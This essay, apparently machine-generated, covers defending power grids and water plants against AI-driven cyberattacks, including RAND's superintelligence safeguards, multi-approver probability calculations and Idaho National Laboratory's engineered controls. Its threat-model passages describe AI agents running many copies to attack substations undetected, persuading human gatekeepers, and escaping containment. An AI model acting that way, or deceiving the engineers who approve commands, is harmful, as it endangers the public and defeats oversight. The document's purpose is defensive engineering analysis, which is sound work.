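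Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They succeeded almost every time on the test's longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so the test could no longer measure how good they were. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law. The curve is also based on tasks that people can do, so it doesn't measure the superhuman abilities that would make an attacker most dangerous.

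Cryptography may offer the closest evidence of that. According to CBS News, AI companies and the US National Security Agency have warned that rapidly advancing AI could undermine the digital defences of online banking, government information and national infrastructure. The agency called the companies' discoveries and possible advances in quantum computing a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information.

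If AI can break cryptography that human specialists consider sound, that matters to utilities because secure gateways use cryptography to distinguish authorised engineers from impostors. But mathematical ability doesn't give an attacker a substation's wiring diagram, and even a superhuman system can't send commands to equipment it has no link to.

Designers can work out the most harmful command their equipment would obey, and the answer doesn't depend on how clever the sender is. They can do this even though they can't test the equipment against a far faster and more capable system.

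### What would a faster attacker speed up?

The fastest events on a power grid are already too fast for people to respond to. On 28 April 2025, operators in Spain spent about half an hour dealing with unusual swings in power and voltage. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off several power plants. About 20 seconds later, more plants disconnected in the south-west. Each loss pushed the voltage higher, which caused further plants to disconnect. Automatic systems cut off customers to try to rebalance the grid, but the collapse continued. By 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first large loss, mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power.

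Spanish investigators found no sign of a cyberattack, but the failure shows that human operators can do almost nothing in the last seconds before a collapse. Automatic equipment controlled the response in those seconds, and some of its actions made the situation worse, because every plant that disconnected to protect itself added to the strain on the others. People mattered in the half hour before the collapse and in the roughly 16 hours it took to restore the whole Spanish grid.

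An attacker that makes decisions in milliseconds therefore gains little in stages where staff are already too slow to intervene, and much more in stages that have traditionally taken hours or months. The table compares some typical times.

| Event | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A relay detects a fault and a breaker opens | About a tenth of a second | Usual performance on high-voltage lines |
| Generators make up for a sudden loss of supply | Within 30 seconds | European requirement for the fastest reserves |
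| Operators restore the balance after losing a large power station | Within 15 minutes | North American reliability rules |
| An AI agent with access to a PLC attacks a simulated process | About 30 minutes per run on average, including failures | Zhou and colleagues |
| An AI agent takes over a well-protected simulated office network | 5 hours at best, 15 hours in the median run | Constantin |
| Defenders discover an intruder | From during the attack to more than five years later | Large Polish heat plant; Volt Typhoon |
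| Defenders patch a known flaw | Hours if they follow NCSC advice; days or weeks if the plant must first schedule an outage | Help Net Security; operators' usual practice |
| A manufacturer replaces a large transformer | Months or longer | Each one is largely custom-built |

AI can shorten any stage of an attack that consists mainly of reading, reasoning and writing code. These stages include studying the target, finding a flaw, building a tool, crossing the office network and correcting mistakes. An AI agent might do in a day the studying that took the hackers at the smaller Polish heat plant more than a week, and it could try another method as soon as one failed.

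Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they can't always fix them as quickly. A plant that has to wait three weeks for an outage to install a patch would remain open to an attacker who needs 15 hours. The difference is largest in operational technology, where patching means stopping equipment that the public depends on.

A faster attacker can't fill a tank faster than the pump's motor allows, or heat a boiler faster than the burner allows. In Muleshoe, staff had at least half an hour to respond while the water tank overflowed. Slow processes like this give people time to notice a problem and take manual control, provided they can trust their readings.

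But some machinery breaks quickly. The Aurora test destroyed a generator in about three minutes, and each damaging jolt took a fraction of a second. Staff can't be the main defence against damage this fast, whoever the attacker is. Designers could therefore sort hazards by how long the equipment takes to break. A trained operator with an independent gauge may be enough for equipment that takes an hour to break, but equipment that breaks in a second needs automatic protection that the attacker can't reprogram.

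### Could many copies black out a country?

In 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined an extreme case: a cyberattack on the US power grid that causes $100 billion in economic damage. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that such an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week.

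No recorded attack has come close to the scale of GovAI's scenario. Measured in person-hours, the scenario is more than 10,000 times as large as the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, which agrees with GovAI's own figure of four orders of magnitude.

An attacker could try to reach that scale by destroying equipment that is hard to replace, or by starting a cascading blackout and then preventing recovery. GovAI found no single technical problem that would prevent either. The main constraint is organisational, because the attacker would have to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Jon Wellinghoff's warning involved only nine well-chosen substations.

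Running many copies of an AI agent would partly ease this constraint. A government that wanted to study 200 substations would once have needed hundreds of specialists, who are scarce and take years to train. It could instead assign one copy to each substation and share what each copy learned with the others. The automated attack on the Polish farms stopped after one failure, but an agent could have worked out why it failed and continued.

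Speed may help even more than numbers, because a large operation has many chances to be discovered. Suppose each of 200 sites has a one in 1,000 chance per day of noticing the intruder, and one discovery warns everyone. The chance of staying hidden everywhere for *d* days is then 0.999 raised to the power of 200 × *d*. That is about 0.2 percent over 30 days, but 67 percent over two days. These figures are only illustrative, and real discoveries don't always raise a general alarm. At the smaller Polish heat plant, for example, managers blamed a contractor. But the calculation shows why an attacker who can prepare in days could attempt an operation that would be too risky if preparation took months.

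Other parts of the constraint would remain. Copies of the same model share blind spots, so one error, like the wrongly addressed relay commands in Ukraine in 2016, could spoil the attack at every site. The agents would also need details of each site that may exist only on paper or in an engineer's memory. None of the tests described above required agents to coordinate an attack across many separate utilities, so there is little direct evidence of how well they would do.

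Sustaining the blackout is probably the hardest part for an attacker. The Iberian collapse cut off more than half as many people as GovAI's scenario requires, but power returned to nearly all of them within a day. To keep the power off for a week, an attacker would have to destroy equipment or keep defeating crews who can disconnect the controls and work by hand. More copies can open more breakers, but the physical protection at each site determines whether they can also ruin transformers and generators.

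GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically against it. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers cause $100 billion in damage would probably pose more serious risks in other areas first. The most capable states may already be able to mount such an attack, but fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside an active conflict. GovAI considers attacks causing $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier and suggests they might make a more useful threshold.

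This conclusion concerns when advances in AI should trigger extra precautions, which is a different decision from how to design a substation. An AI company can tighten its safeguards within weeks if a new model proves dangerous, but a utility may have to live with its choice of relay for 20 years. The utility also has reason to prevent damage far below $100 billion, including the loss of a single generator. And if fear of retaliation restrains the most capable attackers, the equipment may have to withstand them when a war removes that restraint.

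It is therefore reasonable to design new equipment in vital systems to resist at least expert-level agents. Such agents already exist in the laboratory, and open versions may follow within about a year. Assuming a superhuman attacker is more speculative, but it requires little extra where a limit on the machinery itself would stop both kinds of attacker.

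## Can any safeguard hold against an attacker far more capable than its designers?

A pump can't move more water than its motor allows, whoever controls it. Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of RAND, a US research organisation, suggest in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025) that many other safeguards could rest on such limits. They consider an attack by an artificial superintelligence, an AI system that far surpasses the best human minds. It could outwit its opponents, but the laws of mathematics and physics would still apply to it.

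Vermeer and Heitzenrater draw on three kinds of limit. Computational complexity theory describes problems that need more calculation than any computer could finish. Information theory sets limits on what anyone can learn from a message. And an attacker who wants to change something in the physical world has to move matter, which takes time, energy and usually some access to the site. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose safeguards based on these limits as a hypothesis for engineers to test. They haven't shown that a power grid could survive a far more capable attacker.

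### What a safeguard consists of

Vermeer and Heitzenrater analyse safeguards using four components that security engineers already use. An example of how they fit together is a control centre and a substation that share a printed list of random codes. The substation obeys an order only if it comes with the right code.

- Primitives are the basic building blocks, which rest on mathematics or physics. Here the primitive is a random number that nobody can predict.
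- Protocols define how the building blocks work together. The control centre attaches the next code on the list to each order, and the substation then crosses that code off.
- Practices keep the protocol usable in the real world. Someone has to print the list, carry it to the substation, lock it away and replace it before the codes run out.
- Threat models describe what the attacker can do. In this case it can read and alter every message on the line, but it has never seen the list.

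A contractor who photographs the list of codes defeats the safeguard, however random the codes are. The key switch left in the wrong position at the Saudi plant and the factory password at Aliquippa were also failures of practice, which better mathematics would not have prevented.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their idea with a story in which Alice sends Bob a secret message and an AI adversary called AIvan tries to read it. They make AIvan stronger step by step and ask how Alice and Bob could respond.

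At first, AIvan can find encryption keys stored on a computer, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. Electronic equipment also gives off faint signals that an eavesdropper might pick up, so they block these with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that stops radio waves. In case AIvan can break ordinary encryption, they adopt post-quantum algorithms, which rely on mathematical problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. Finally, in case AIvan has invented new physics, they switch to a one-time pad, a list of truly random digits that both of them hold and use only once.

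Each layer forces AIvan to use more time, computing power or energy, and makes Alice and Bob more likely to notice the attack. The layers also add work for the defenders. Two people can exchange a one-time pad by hand, but a utility with a thousand substations would have to keep delivering pads to each of them for decades.

### Proofs and assumptions

The last two steps in the story look like stronger and weaker versions of the same defence, but they rest on very different foundations.

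Suppose Alice's message is a single order, either "open the breaker" or "close the breaker". She and Bob have tossed a coin in advance and kept the result secret. If it came up heads, Alice sends the true order, and if it came up tails, she sends the opposite. AIvan intercepts the word "open". That means "open" if the coin was heads and "close" if it was tails, and the two are equally likely, so AIvan knows no more than before. A longer message needs one toss for each binary digit. In general, for any message *m* and any intercepted text *c*,

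P(message = *m* | intercepted text = *c*) = P(message = *m*).

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a proof in 1949 that a one-time pad is unbreakable if its key is random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused. A faster computer or a better mathematician can't break it, because the intercepted text contains no information about what the message says.

The proof holds only if the pad is random, secret, as long as the message, and never reused. During the Second World War, a Soviet factory printed some pages of its pads more than once, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read parts of roughly 3,000 messages. The proof also wouldn't hold if AIvan could use new physics to read the pad through the wall of a safe.

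It also covers only secrecy, which is rarely what a substation needs most. AIvan can't read the intercepted order, but it can still switch it between "open" and "close" before passing it on, so that Bob does the opposite of what Alice wanted. The printed list prevents this if each line has two random ten-digit codes, one for "open" and one for "close". Intercepting one code reveals nothing about the other, so AIvan has a one in ten billion chance of guessing it, and Bob discards the line after a wrong guess. AIvan could still block the order or deliver it late.

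Post-quantum algorithms have no such proof. They are secure only if nobody finds a quick way to solve the underlying problems, and designers can't tell in advance whether somebody will. For example, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in other, widely used cryptography, they noted that the weaknesses "have always existed".

Physical limits on computing don't remove this uncertainty, because a better algorithm can weaken a safeguard without breaking any law of physics. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes work by Roman Yampolskiy that lists researchers who have calculated the greatest speed any computer could reach. One of them, Hans Bremermann, put it at about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of computer. Even if every bit could test one key, a one-kilogram machine would need nearly 3 × 10¹⁹ years to try every 256-bit key, about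 two billion times the age of the universe. But in 1996 Lov Grover published a quantum search method that needs only about the square root of the number of steps. At Bremermann's speed, the machine would then finish in a tiny fraction of a second. Nobody can build a computer remotely that fast, so the keys remain safe from this method in practice.

Complexity theory also leaves a gap between what is hard in theory and what is hard in practice. Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that even a superhuman intelligence couldn't solve some classes of problem well. He concedes that many of the results concern worst cases, and that AI often copes with methods that are good enough. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that a problem can be hard in general but easy to solve in a particular instance.

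Attackers usually need to find only one attack that works. There are about 2.7 × 10²¹ ways to choose nine substations out of 1,000, so nobody could simulate the loss of every set. But an attacker needs only one set whose loss would do enough damage, even if it isn't the worst.

Defenders face the same limits. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that strict containment would require simulating a program that could be as general as any computer program, with input as complex as the state of the world. No method can do that reliably for every program. A utility can avoid the general problem by keeping its equipment simple. Engineers can check every combination of command and internal state in a device that accepts only four commands and has few states, but they can't do this for a device that runs any program a remote user loads.

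| What the safeguard rests on | Example | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | A correctly used one-time pad | A stolen or reused pad |
| A physical limit | The most water a pump can move | Someone who changes the equipment |
| An unproved mathematical assumption | Post-quantum encryption | A new algorithm or a stolen key |
| Human judgement | An engineer who refuses a suspicious order | Persuasion or false information |

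### Have these safeguards already failed?

One critic of the RAND paper objects that human attackers have already beaten most of the safeguards it recommends. Stuxnet crossed an air gap. A Faraday cage and strong encryption are useless if someone inside gives away the key. Limiting how much data can pass through a connection may not help much either, because an order to open a breaker can be a single bit.

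The objection is right that none of these safeguards is enough alone. But Vermeer and Heitzenrater want safeguards that "deny, delay, and expose" an attack, and they don't promise invulnerability. Stuxnet also supports their view, because the air gap at Natanz delayed the worm's makers.

Whether such delays would matter to a superintelligence depends on what causes them. AI is shortening the time it takes to study a plant and write the attack code, but a contractor still takes just as long to carry a USB stick through the gate, and may be caught.

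The critic's second worry is that people can be manipulated. In the AI box experiments of the early 2000s, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI that tried to persuade a human gatekeeper, through typed conversation, to let it out. He often succeeded, but some gatekeepers refused. The experiments show that persuasion can work, but there were too few games to usefully estimate how often. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think an AI couldn't count on persuading people and would risk exposure each time it tried. They suggest requiring several people to approve an action, to make persuasion even harder.

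A more serious problem is that utilities may need years to upgrade their equipment, and AI could improve a great deal in that time. Repeatedly reassessing the defences, as the RAND paper recommends, won't help if the attacker improves faster than the utility can respond. This is a strong objection to relying on upgrades to old plants, but a weaker one for equipment that a utility is about to buy anyway. It is also a reason to prefer safeguards that don't need an update whenever a better model appears.

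A superintelligence could also attack in ways nobody had defended against. It might invent a weapon, or kill enough people to frighten the rest into submission. Protecting substations wouldn't stop that, so the RAND proposal can't be a complete answer to the danger of superintelligence. A utility has a narrower reason to adopt it, which is to keep the power on during attacks through its control system. The critic also sees one large advantage in protecting the target: it works no matter who built or controls the AI, whereas safeguards inside one model do nothing about a different model whose owner has removed them.

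### How much do three approvals help?

A utility that requires several people to approve an order could split a secret code among them, so that deceiving one person doesn't reveal it. Suppose that reprogramming a safety controller requires the code, and that one digit of the code is 7. Three engineers hold the numbers 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 17, and the last digit of the total is the digit of the code. If the utility chose the first two numbers at random and calculated the third to fit, an attacker who completely deceives two engineers and gets their numbers still learns nothing about the digit, because the missing number could make it anything from 0 to 9.

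The mathematics doesn't help if the attacker deceives all three. Suppose a forged order has a 0.2 chance of deceiving each engineer, and that each decides independently. The chance that all three approve it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or less than one in a hundred. But software doesn't tire of asking. If nobody notices the failures, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

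Now suppose each failure has a 50 percent chance of being noticed and ending the campaign. To make a second attempt, the attacker has to fail and escape notice, which has a probability of 0.992 × 0.5 = 0.496. Even with no limit on the number of attempts, its total chance of success is

0.008 ÷ (1 − 0.496) ≈ 0.016.

Noticing half of the failed attacks protects the system far more than adding a fourth engineer, which would still leave the attacker a 15 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred unnoticed attempts.

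This assumes that the engineers make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same screen, one convincing forgery may deceive them all, and the attacker's chance of success on a single attempt returns to 0.2.

| | One attempt | A hundred unnoticed attempts | Half of failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three engineers who judge independently | 0.008 | 0.55 | 0.016 |
| Three engineers deceived by the same forgery | 0.2 | Almost 1 | 0.33 |

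The numbers in the second row are the same as for a single engineer. The other two add delay and paperwork, but no protection.

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost $1.46 billion on 21 February 2025 from a wallet that required signatures from three of six people to move money. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), three people signed what looked like a legitimate transaction, but North Korean hackers had replaced it with one that gave them control of the wallet. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that all the signers used the same web interface, which the hackers had compromised. The signatures were valid and came from separate people, but those people all relied on the same source of information.

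For a utility, independence would mean each approver checks the order in a different way. One might telephone the engineer who supposedly requested it, using a number from a printed list. Another might go to the plant and read a gauge that isn't connected to the control system. A refusal should block further requests until someone has investigated. Otherwise staff may dismiss the refusal as a glitch, much as the Saudi plant's staff did with the first shutdown in 2017.

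Approvals can delay genuine orders. An attacker could cause delays on purpose by sending clumsy forgeries that have to be investigated. Operators who must rebalance a grid within 15 minutes can't wait for somebody to drive to a substation. Approvals therefore suit rare and dangerous changes, such as reprogramming a safety system, better than everyday operation.

It would also fail against an attacker that was persuasive enough. If each engineer had a 90 percent chance of being deceived, all three would approve a forged order 73 percent of the time. A utility would need 46 independent approvers to bring the chance back below 0.8 percent. Nobody knows whether an AI could become that persuasive with trained staff who expect attempts to deceive them, so relying on approval alone to prevent a disaster would be unwise.

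### A test for safeguards

Given the weaknesses of approval, designers can ask whether a safeguard depends on the defender being cleverer or quicker than the attacker, or on a fact the attacker cannot change.

A security team watching the network must be quicker than the intruder, and an engineer examining a suspicious order must be clever enough to see through it. Both safeguards are worth having because most attackers will be far from superhuman, but they become less useful as attackers improve. Post-quantum encryption, which relies on a mathematical assumption, is harder to classify. An attacker can't change whether the assumption is true, but it may be the first to discover that the assumption is false.

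The key switch on the Saudi safety controllers could have passed the test. With the switch set to "run" and the key locked in a drawer, no message could have changed the control program, however capable the sender. But someone on site could turn the key, and someone had. Designers therefore also have to ask who could change the fact a safeguard depends on, and whether they could do it remotely. A remote attacker could try to persuade an employee to turn the key, but it would need a willing or deceived person at every plant it wanted to reprogram, and an AI agent couldn't supply those people by running more copies of itself.

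## Which kinds of damage can be made impossible to cause by remote command?

A float switch can keep a tank from overflowing even when an attacker controls the pump. The float rises with the liquid and, at a set height, cuts the pump's power supply, so the pump stops even if the attacker orders it to run. *CCE Phase 4* (Miller and Freeman, 2020) gives this as an example of a protection, meaning a change that makes a harmful event impossible to cause by cyber means alone.

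Idaho National Laboratory's method, consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE), starts from the assumption that a determined attacker will get in. The laboratory's *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells engineers to assume that the attacker already has every password and network address, understands the equipment, and has all the tools and expertise it needs. Those assumptions cover most of what a far more capable attacker could gain by being clever.

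### The Idaho method

The method has four phases. In the first, a utility's managers and engineers rank the worst things that could happen to it. They set a threshold, such as a transmission outage that costs more than $1 million to repair, and list events that would cross it, including accidents and natural disasters whose effects an attacker might reproduce. They remove any that nobody could cause through a computer, then score the rest 0, 1, 3 or 5 on criteria such as the area affected, the length of the outage, the danger to people and the cost.

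Another criterion is how widely the utility uses the technology under attack. Freeman and colleagues describe a utility that installs the same make of remote terminal unit at every site, which simplifies work for its field crews. If an attacker corrupted all the units, the utility might not have enough people to replace them, even if each one were easy to replace. An attacker that can run hundreds of copies of itself makes such a widespread attack more likely.

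In the second phase, the team maps the systems and processes that each of the worst events depends on, and looks for places where one part of the system relies on another without checking it. The laboratory recently helped a natural gas company find out how an attacker could disrupt enough of the gas supply to affect power stations. Oberhaus (2025) reports in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* that the team analysed thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the problem down to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices.

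The team then plans the attack by working out which devices the attacker would have to control, what the attacker would need to know about them, and where to find that information. For the tank, that information would include the make of the PLC and the stored value that starts the pump.

In the last phase, the team tries to make the event impossible. If that can't be done, or would interfere too much with the plant's work, the team falls back on what Miller and Freeman call mitigations, which help staff detect an attack, contain it or recover from it. Miller and Freeman mention a Ukrainian power company that found intruders in its office network months before the 2015 blackouts and tried to shut them out. It failed, but the trouble it caused them may have spared it from the attack. If so, the defence worked because the intruders had easier targets. An attacker that can go after every utility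 at once has less reason to skip the difficult ones.

### Engineered controls

The laboratory's broader approach, cyber-informed engineering, applies similar thinking to the whole life of a system, from first sketch to retirement. Culler, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States*, list twelve principles. Some of them, such as layered defences and control over suppliers, would be familiar to any security manager. Others are decisions for engineers:

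- Consequence-focused design means deciding first what the system must always do and what it must never do.
- Design simplification means leaving out features that the critical functions don't need.
- Planned resilience means preparing to carry on even if part of the system fails or falls under an attacker's control.
- Engineered controls are physical or hard-wired features that limit the damage whatever the software commands.

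Engineered controls matter most here because they are the only ones on the list that still work when an attacker has complete command of the software. *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) uses the term more broadly to include some changes to a system's logic. Those changes are weaker because an attacker who can reprogram the controller can reverse them. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* presents cyber-informed engineering as an addition to ordinary cyber security, not a replacement for it.

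Many engineered controls are much older than computers, including the relief valve, which engineers have fitted to pressure vessels since the 17th century. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure inside the vessel forces it open, which lets out steam, gas or liquid and keeps the vessel from bursting. No command can hold the valve closed. It can still fail if it has corroded, if somebody has shut another valve between it and the vessel, or if the pressure rises faster than the opening can release it. An attacker could also force a release, which would be serious if the vessel held a toxic gas.

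A mechanical overspeed trip prevents a steam turbine from spinning so fast that it tears itself apart. A small spring-loaded bolt turns with the shaft. At about 110 percent of normal speed, the bolt moves outward far enough to strike a lever, which shuts off the steam. Dirt or rust can jam the bolt or the steam valve, so staff have to test them. Many newer turbines have electronic trips instead. These are easier to test, but designers have to make sure nobody can change their settings remotely.

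The overspeed trip protects only against excessive speed, so it would not have saved the generator in the Aurora test, which broke because it was out of step with the grid. Tim Roxey, formerly of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, built a prototype device to protect machines from that danger. The device is about the size of two stacked decks of cards and sits between the control system and the switches that supply a large pump or other rotating machine. A simple circuit monitors the grid's alternating current and blocks any switching command that would put the machine out of step. The device has no network connection, and nobody can reprogram it, according to Fairley's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids*.

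Roxey's device and the float switch are both hard-wired interlocks, circuits that block an action unless some physical condition holds. An interlock usually fails because of something on site, either a technician who bypasses it for maintenance and forgets to reconnect it or a sensor that sticks. Designers can also defeat it by running its wires through a programmable device.

Physical rate limits can prevent damage caused by sudden changes. If a large valve on a water main closes too quickly, it can create a pressure wave that bursts the pipe. A motor geared to take several minutes to close the valve prevents this, whatever the operator or attacker commands. However, the valve will also close slowly in an emergency. Rate limits also give little protection against slow damage, because even a small pump can overfill a tank if it runs all night. A limit stored only in the controller's memory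 gives no protection against an attacker, who can change it.

The last common control is a switch beside the machine whose "hand" position cuts off remote commands and lets someone on site run it. While the switch is in that position, nobody can hijack the machine remotely. If staff normally leave it on automatic, someone has to reach the switch to end an attack, and by then the machine may be broken. It also fails if the "hand" signal passes through the same controller that the attacker has taken over, or if no one on duty knows how to run the machine.

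### An example with chlorine

Engineers often design for one failure at a time because unrelated failures seldom coincide, but an attacker can cause several together. Freeman and colleagues warn that an attacker who recognises a plant's backup systems may misuse several systems at once.

Consider an imaginary water works that treats 10,000 cubic metres a day, or 417 an hour. It disinfects the water with chlorine, normally at 2 milligrams per litre. The designers worry that an attacker will order too much, so they install a dosing pump that physically can't deliver more than 2.5 kilograms an hour. One gram per cubic metre is the same as one milligram per litre, so the highest possible dose at full flow is

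2,500 grams per hour ÷ 417 cubic metres per hour ≈ 6 milligrams per litre.

Some of the chlorine reacts with impurities, so the water leaving the plant would contain somewhat less. The World Health Organization's guideline value for chlorine in drinking water is 5 milligrams per litre. The pump's limit therefore seems to solve the problem while leaving operators room to raise the dose when the river is dirty.

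But the dose also depends on the amount of water. If the attacker runs the dosing pump at its maximum and cuts the flow to a tenth, the same 2.5 kilograms go into 41.7 cubic metres, and the dose rises to 60 milligrams per litre. The pump stays within its limit, and a low flow is not dangerous by itself.

A hard-wired flow switch in the pipe where the chlorine enters can cut power to the dosing pump whenever the flow falls below, say, 333 cubic metres an hour (80 percent of the maximum). This limits the chlorine dose to 7.5 milligrams per litre.

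The designers should also look for other ways an attacker could cause the same damage. Many plants have a standby pump in case the first one breaks. If the attacker can run both at once, every figure doubles. A changeover switch that can power only one pump at a time prevents that.

| Attacker's commands | Chlorine (kg per hour) | Water (cubic metres per hour) | Dose (mg per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
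| One pump at maximum | 2.5 | 417 | 6 |
| One pump at maximum, flow cut to a tenth | 2.5 | 41.7 | 60 |
| Both pumps at maximum | 5 | 417 | 12 |
| Both pumps at maximum, flow cut to a tenth | 5 | 41.7 | 120 |
| Any of these, with the flow switch and changeover switch fitted | At most 2.5 | At least 333 while dosing | At most 7.5 |

An attacker now can't poison the town with chlorine by remote command, but could still make the plant send out unchlorinated water by switching off the dosing pump, or by lowering the flow until the flow switch turns the pump off. To prevent this, the designers need another circuit that shuts the plant's outlet whenever the chlorine stops. An attack would then stop the supply of treated water, and the town would rely on its storage tanks. A full tank of 5,000 cubic metres would last about 12 hours at the normal rate of use.

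The flow switch would also disrupt ordinary operation by stopping the plant on nights when demand is low, unless the operators ran the plant at full flow for part of the day and stored the water. Miller and Freeman warn that any design change can introduce new risks, and they recommend a review before making one.

Checking every combination of commands soon becomes impractical. A plant with 20 devices that can each be on or off has more than a million possible combinations, even ignoring order and timing. It is usually easier to work backwards from the harm. A chlorine overdose always requires too much chlorine for the amount of water passing the dosing point, so a control at that point covers even combinations the designers never thought of.

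A relief valve has the same advantage, because it responds to the pressure in the vessel and not to the commands that raised it. But engineers in the oil and chemical industries usually size relief valves for the worst single cause of excess pressure and ignore the chance that unrelated causes will coincide. An attacker who can close an outlet, open a feed valve and turn off the cooling at the same time may raise the pressure faster than such a valve can release it. Engineers who want to resist a far more capable attacker would have to repeat the calculation for the worst combination of causes, and might need a larger valve.

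### When is it safe to stop?

Lampe and colleagues use the example of a large battery to show what engineered controls can't do. The battery consists of modules, and software disconnects a module when its temperature exceeds a stored limit. If an attacker raises the limit, the battery may overheat and catch fire. A separate thermostat, set 10 degrees above the software's original limit, prevents this by disconnecting the module without involving the software. But the thermostat can't stop an attacker from lowering the limit so that modules disconnect at ordinary temperatures and the battery can't supply power in a blackout.

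Most engineered controls can stop equipment from doing too much, but they can't make it work. With them in place, an attack that would have destroyed equipment interrupts service instead. That is often a much better outcome, because staff can restart an undamaged turbine in hours or days, while replacing a wrecked one may take many months. Whether it is good enough depends on what happens when the equipment stops.

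Stopping a chemical reactor is usually safe. The safety system cuts off the ingredients, cools the vessel and, if necessary, releases the pressure. Some reactions continue for a while after the flow of ingredients stops, so the cooling has to work without the hijacked controls, for example by letting water run down from a tank above. The reactor can then sit idle for as long as the investigation takes. The company loses production, but nobody outside the plant depends on the reactor from minute to minute.

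A power station can also shut down without damaging its own machinery, but the grid then has to replace its output within seconds. Operators of the continental European grid keep enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. Customers won't notice if an attacker shuts down one 500-megawatt station, but if it shuts down eight together, the grid loses 4,000 megawatts, and automatic equipment may have to cut off customers to prevent a collapse. All eight turbines would be undamaged, and every safety device would have worked as designed. Spain's 2025 blackout developed in a similar way, without an attacker.

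Freeman and colleagues describe attacks that would not need to target a power station. An attacker might trigger the automatic schemes that cut off customers to save the grid, or spread a worm through a city's smart meters, many of which can disconnect a home remotely. Neither attack would break anything, so a design review limited to equipment damage would miss both.

Duane Highley, who ran an electricity cooperative in Arkansas, told US senators in 2016 that engineers design the grid to meet peak demand with its most critical facilities out of service (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, hearing record for *S. 3018, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act*, 2017). He said this redundancy was why no customer lost power when gunmen damaged a Californian substation in 2013. But planners decide how many simultaneous losses to allow for mainly with storms and breakdowns in mind,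 and an attacker running many copies can try to cause more.

Where stopping the equipment would do harm, designers need a mode in which it keeps running with fewer functions. The table lists some possibilities.

| System | What happens if it stops | A reduced state that maintains the service |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | The company loses production | Usually unnecessary |
| Water works | The town has water until its storage runs out | Pumps run at fixed speed, and staff set the chlorine dose by hand |
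| Power station | Little, unless many others stop too | The station follows the grid's frequency using its own instruments, with no outside commands |
| Hospital's local power system | Patients may lose life support | Staff run the generators by hand |

Culler and colleagues suggest that US states write such requirements into their grants for energy projects. In their example, a hospital's local power system must run for seven days even if its automation is unavailable, and the applicant has to explain how staff would operate it manually.

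A reduced state is harder to design than a safe stop. Equipment that keeps running can still break, so it needs its relief valves and overspeed trips even more than in normal operation. It will probably be less efficient, and it must not depend on any device that the attacker may have corrupted. Lampe and colleagues describe an owner who chose a safe stop instead. The owner's factory could run on ordinary grid power, so the owner would accept losing its local solar and battery system in an attack, but nothing worse. The designers gave operators an accessible switch to disconnect that system from the network and a procedure for shutting it down.

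One plant can use both approaches. The reduced state keeps the service going while the equipment is within its physical limits, and the safe stop takes over if the equipment crosses them. For the grid, it matters most that an attacker can't push many sites past their limits at once. Physical separation between sites and different makes of equipment make that harder, although different makes also require more training and spare parts.

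### The "retro" bill

The US Congress has considered returning some equipment to simpler controls. In 2015, Michael Assante, who had led the Aurora test, joined Roxey and Andrew Bochman in calling on utilities to isolate their most critical equipment from increasingly complex control networks. Two months later, Ukraine had its first blackout caused by a cyberattack, and crews restored power by working switches by hand.

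Senators Angus King and Jim Risch introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in 2016. The Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Risch Reintroduce Legislation to Protect Energy Grid from Cyber-Attacks* (2017) describes a "retro" approach that would replace key computer-connected devices with human operators or analogue devices, which run no software. An attacker would then have to touch the equipment. King told a hearing that the US Naval Academy had gone back to teaching navigation by the stars because "you can't hack a sextant". He also said he didn't want to dumb down the grid, only to add analogue devices and people at certain critical points.

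The witnesses supported the bill, or at least its goals, but several had doubts about its central idea. Brent Stacey of Idaho National Laboratory said that returning to large-scale manual control was not feasible, because utilities rely on automation to use renewable energy, serve rural areas and balance supply with demand. This is a strong argument against a manual grid, but the sponsors were not proposing one. A utility could keep its automation and still fit a device like Roxey's to its largest pumps.

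Robin Manning of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, raised a harder objection. He said engineers had added complexity to the grid on purpose, and it had made the grid more reliable. If he is right, removing digital controls could prevent some attacks but cause a larger number of ordinary outages. The objection is weaker against devices added to the existing controls, such as a float switch or a relief valve. These sometimes trip when they shouldn't, but the plant keeps the benefits of its automation the rest of the time.

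Other witnesses worried about duplication and rigid rules. Patricia Hoffman of the Department of Energy noted that existing standards already required many energy companies to assess their weaknesses, though she thought the national laboratories could fill a gap. Highley and the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, asked Congress to avoid a single solution for every utility.

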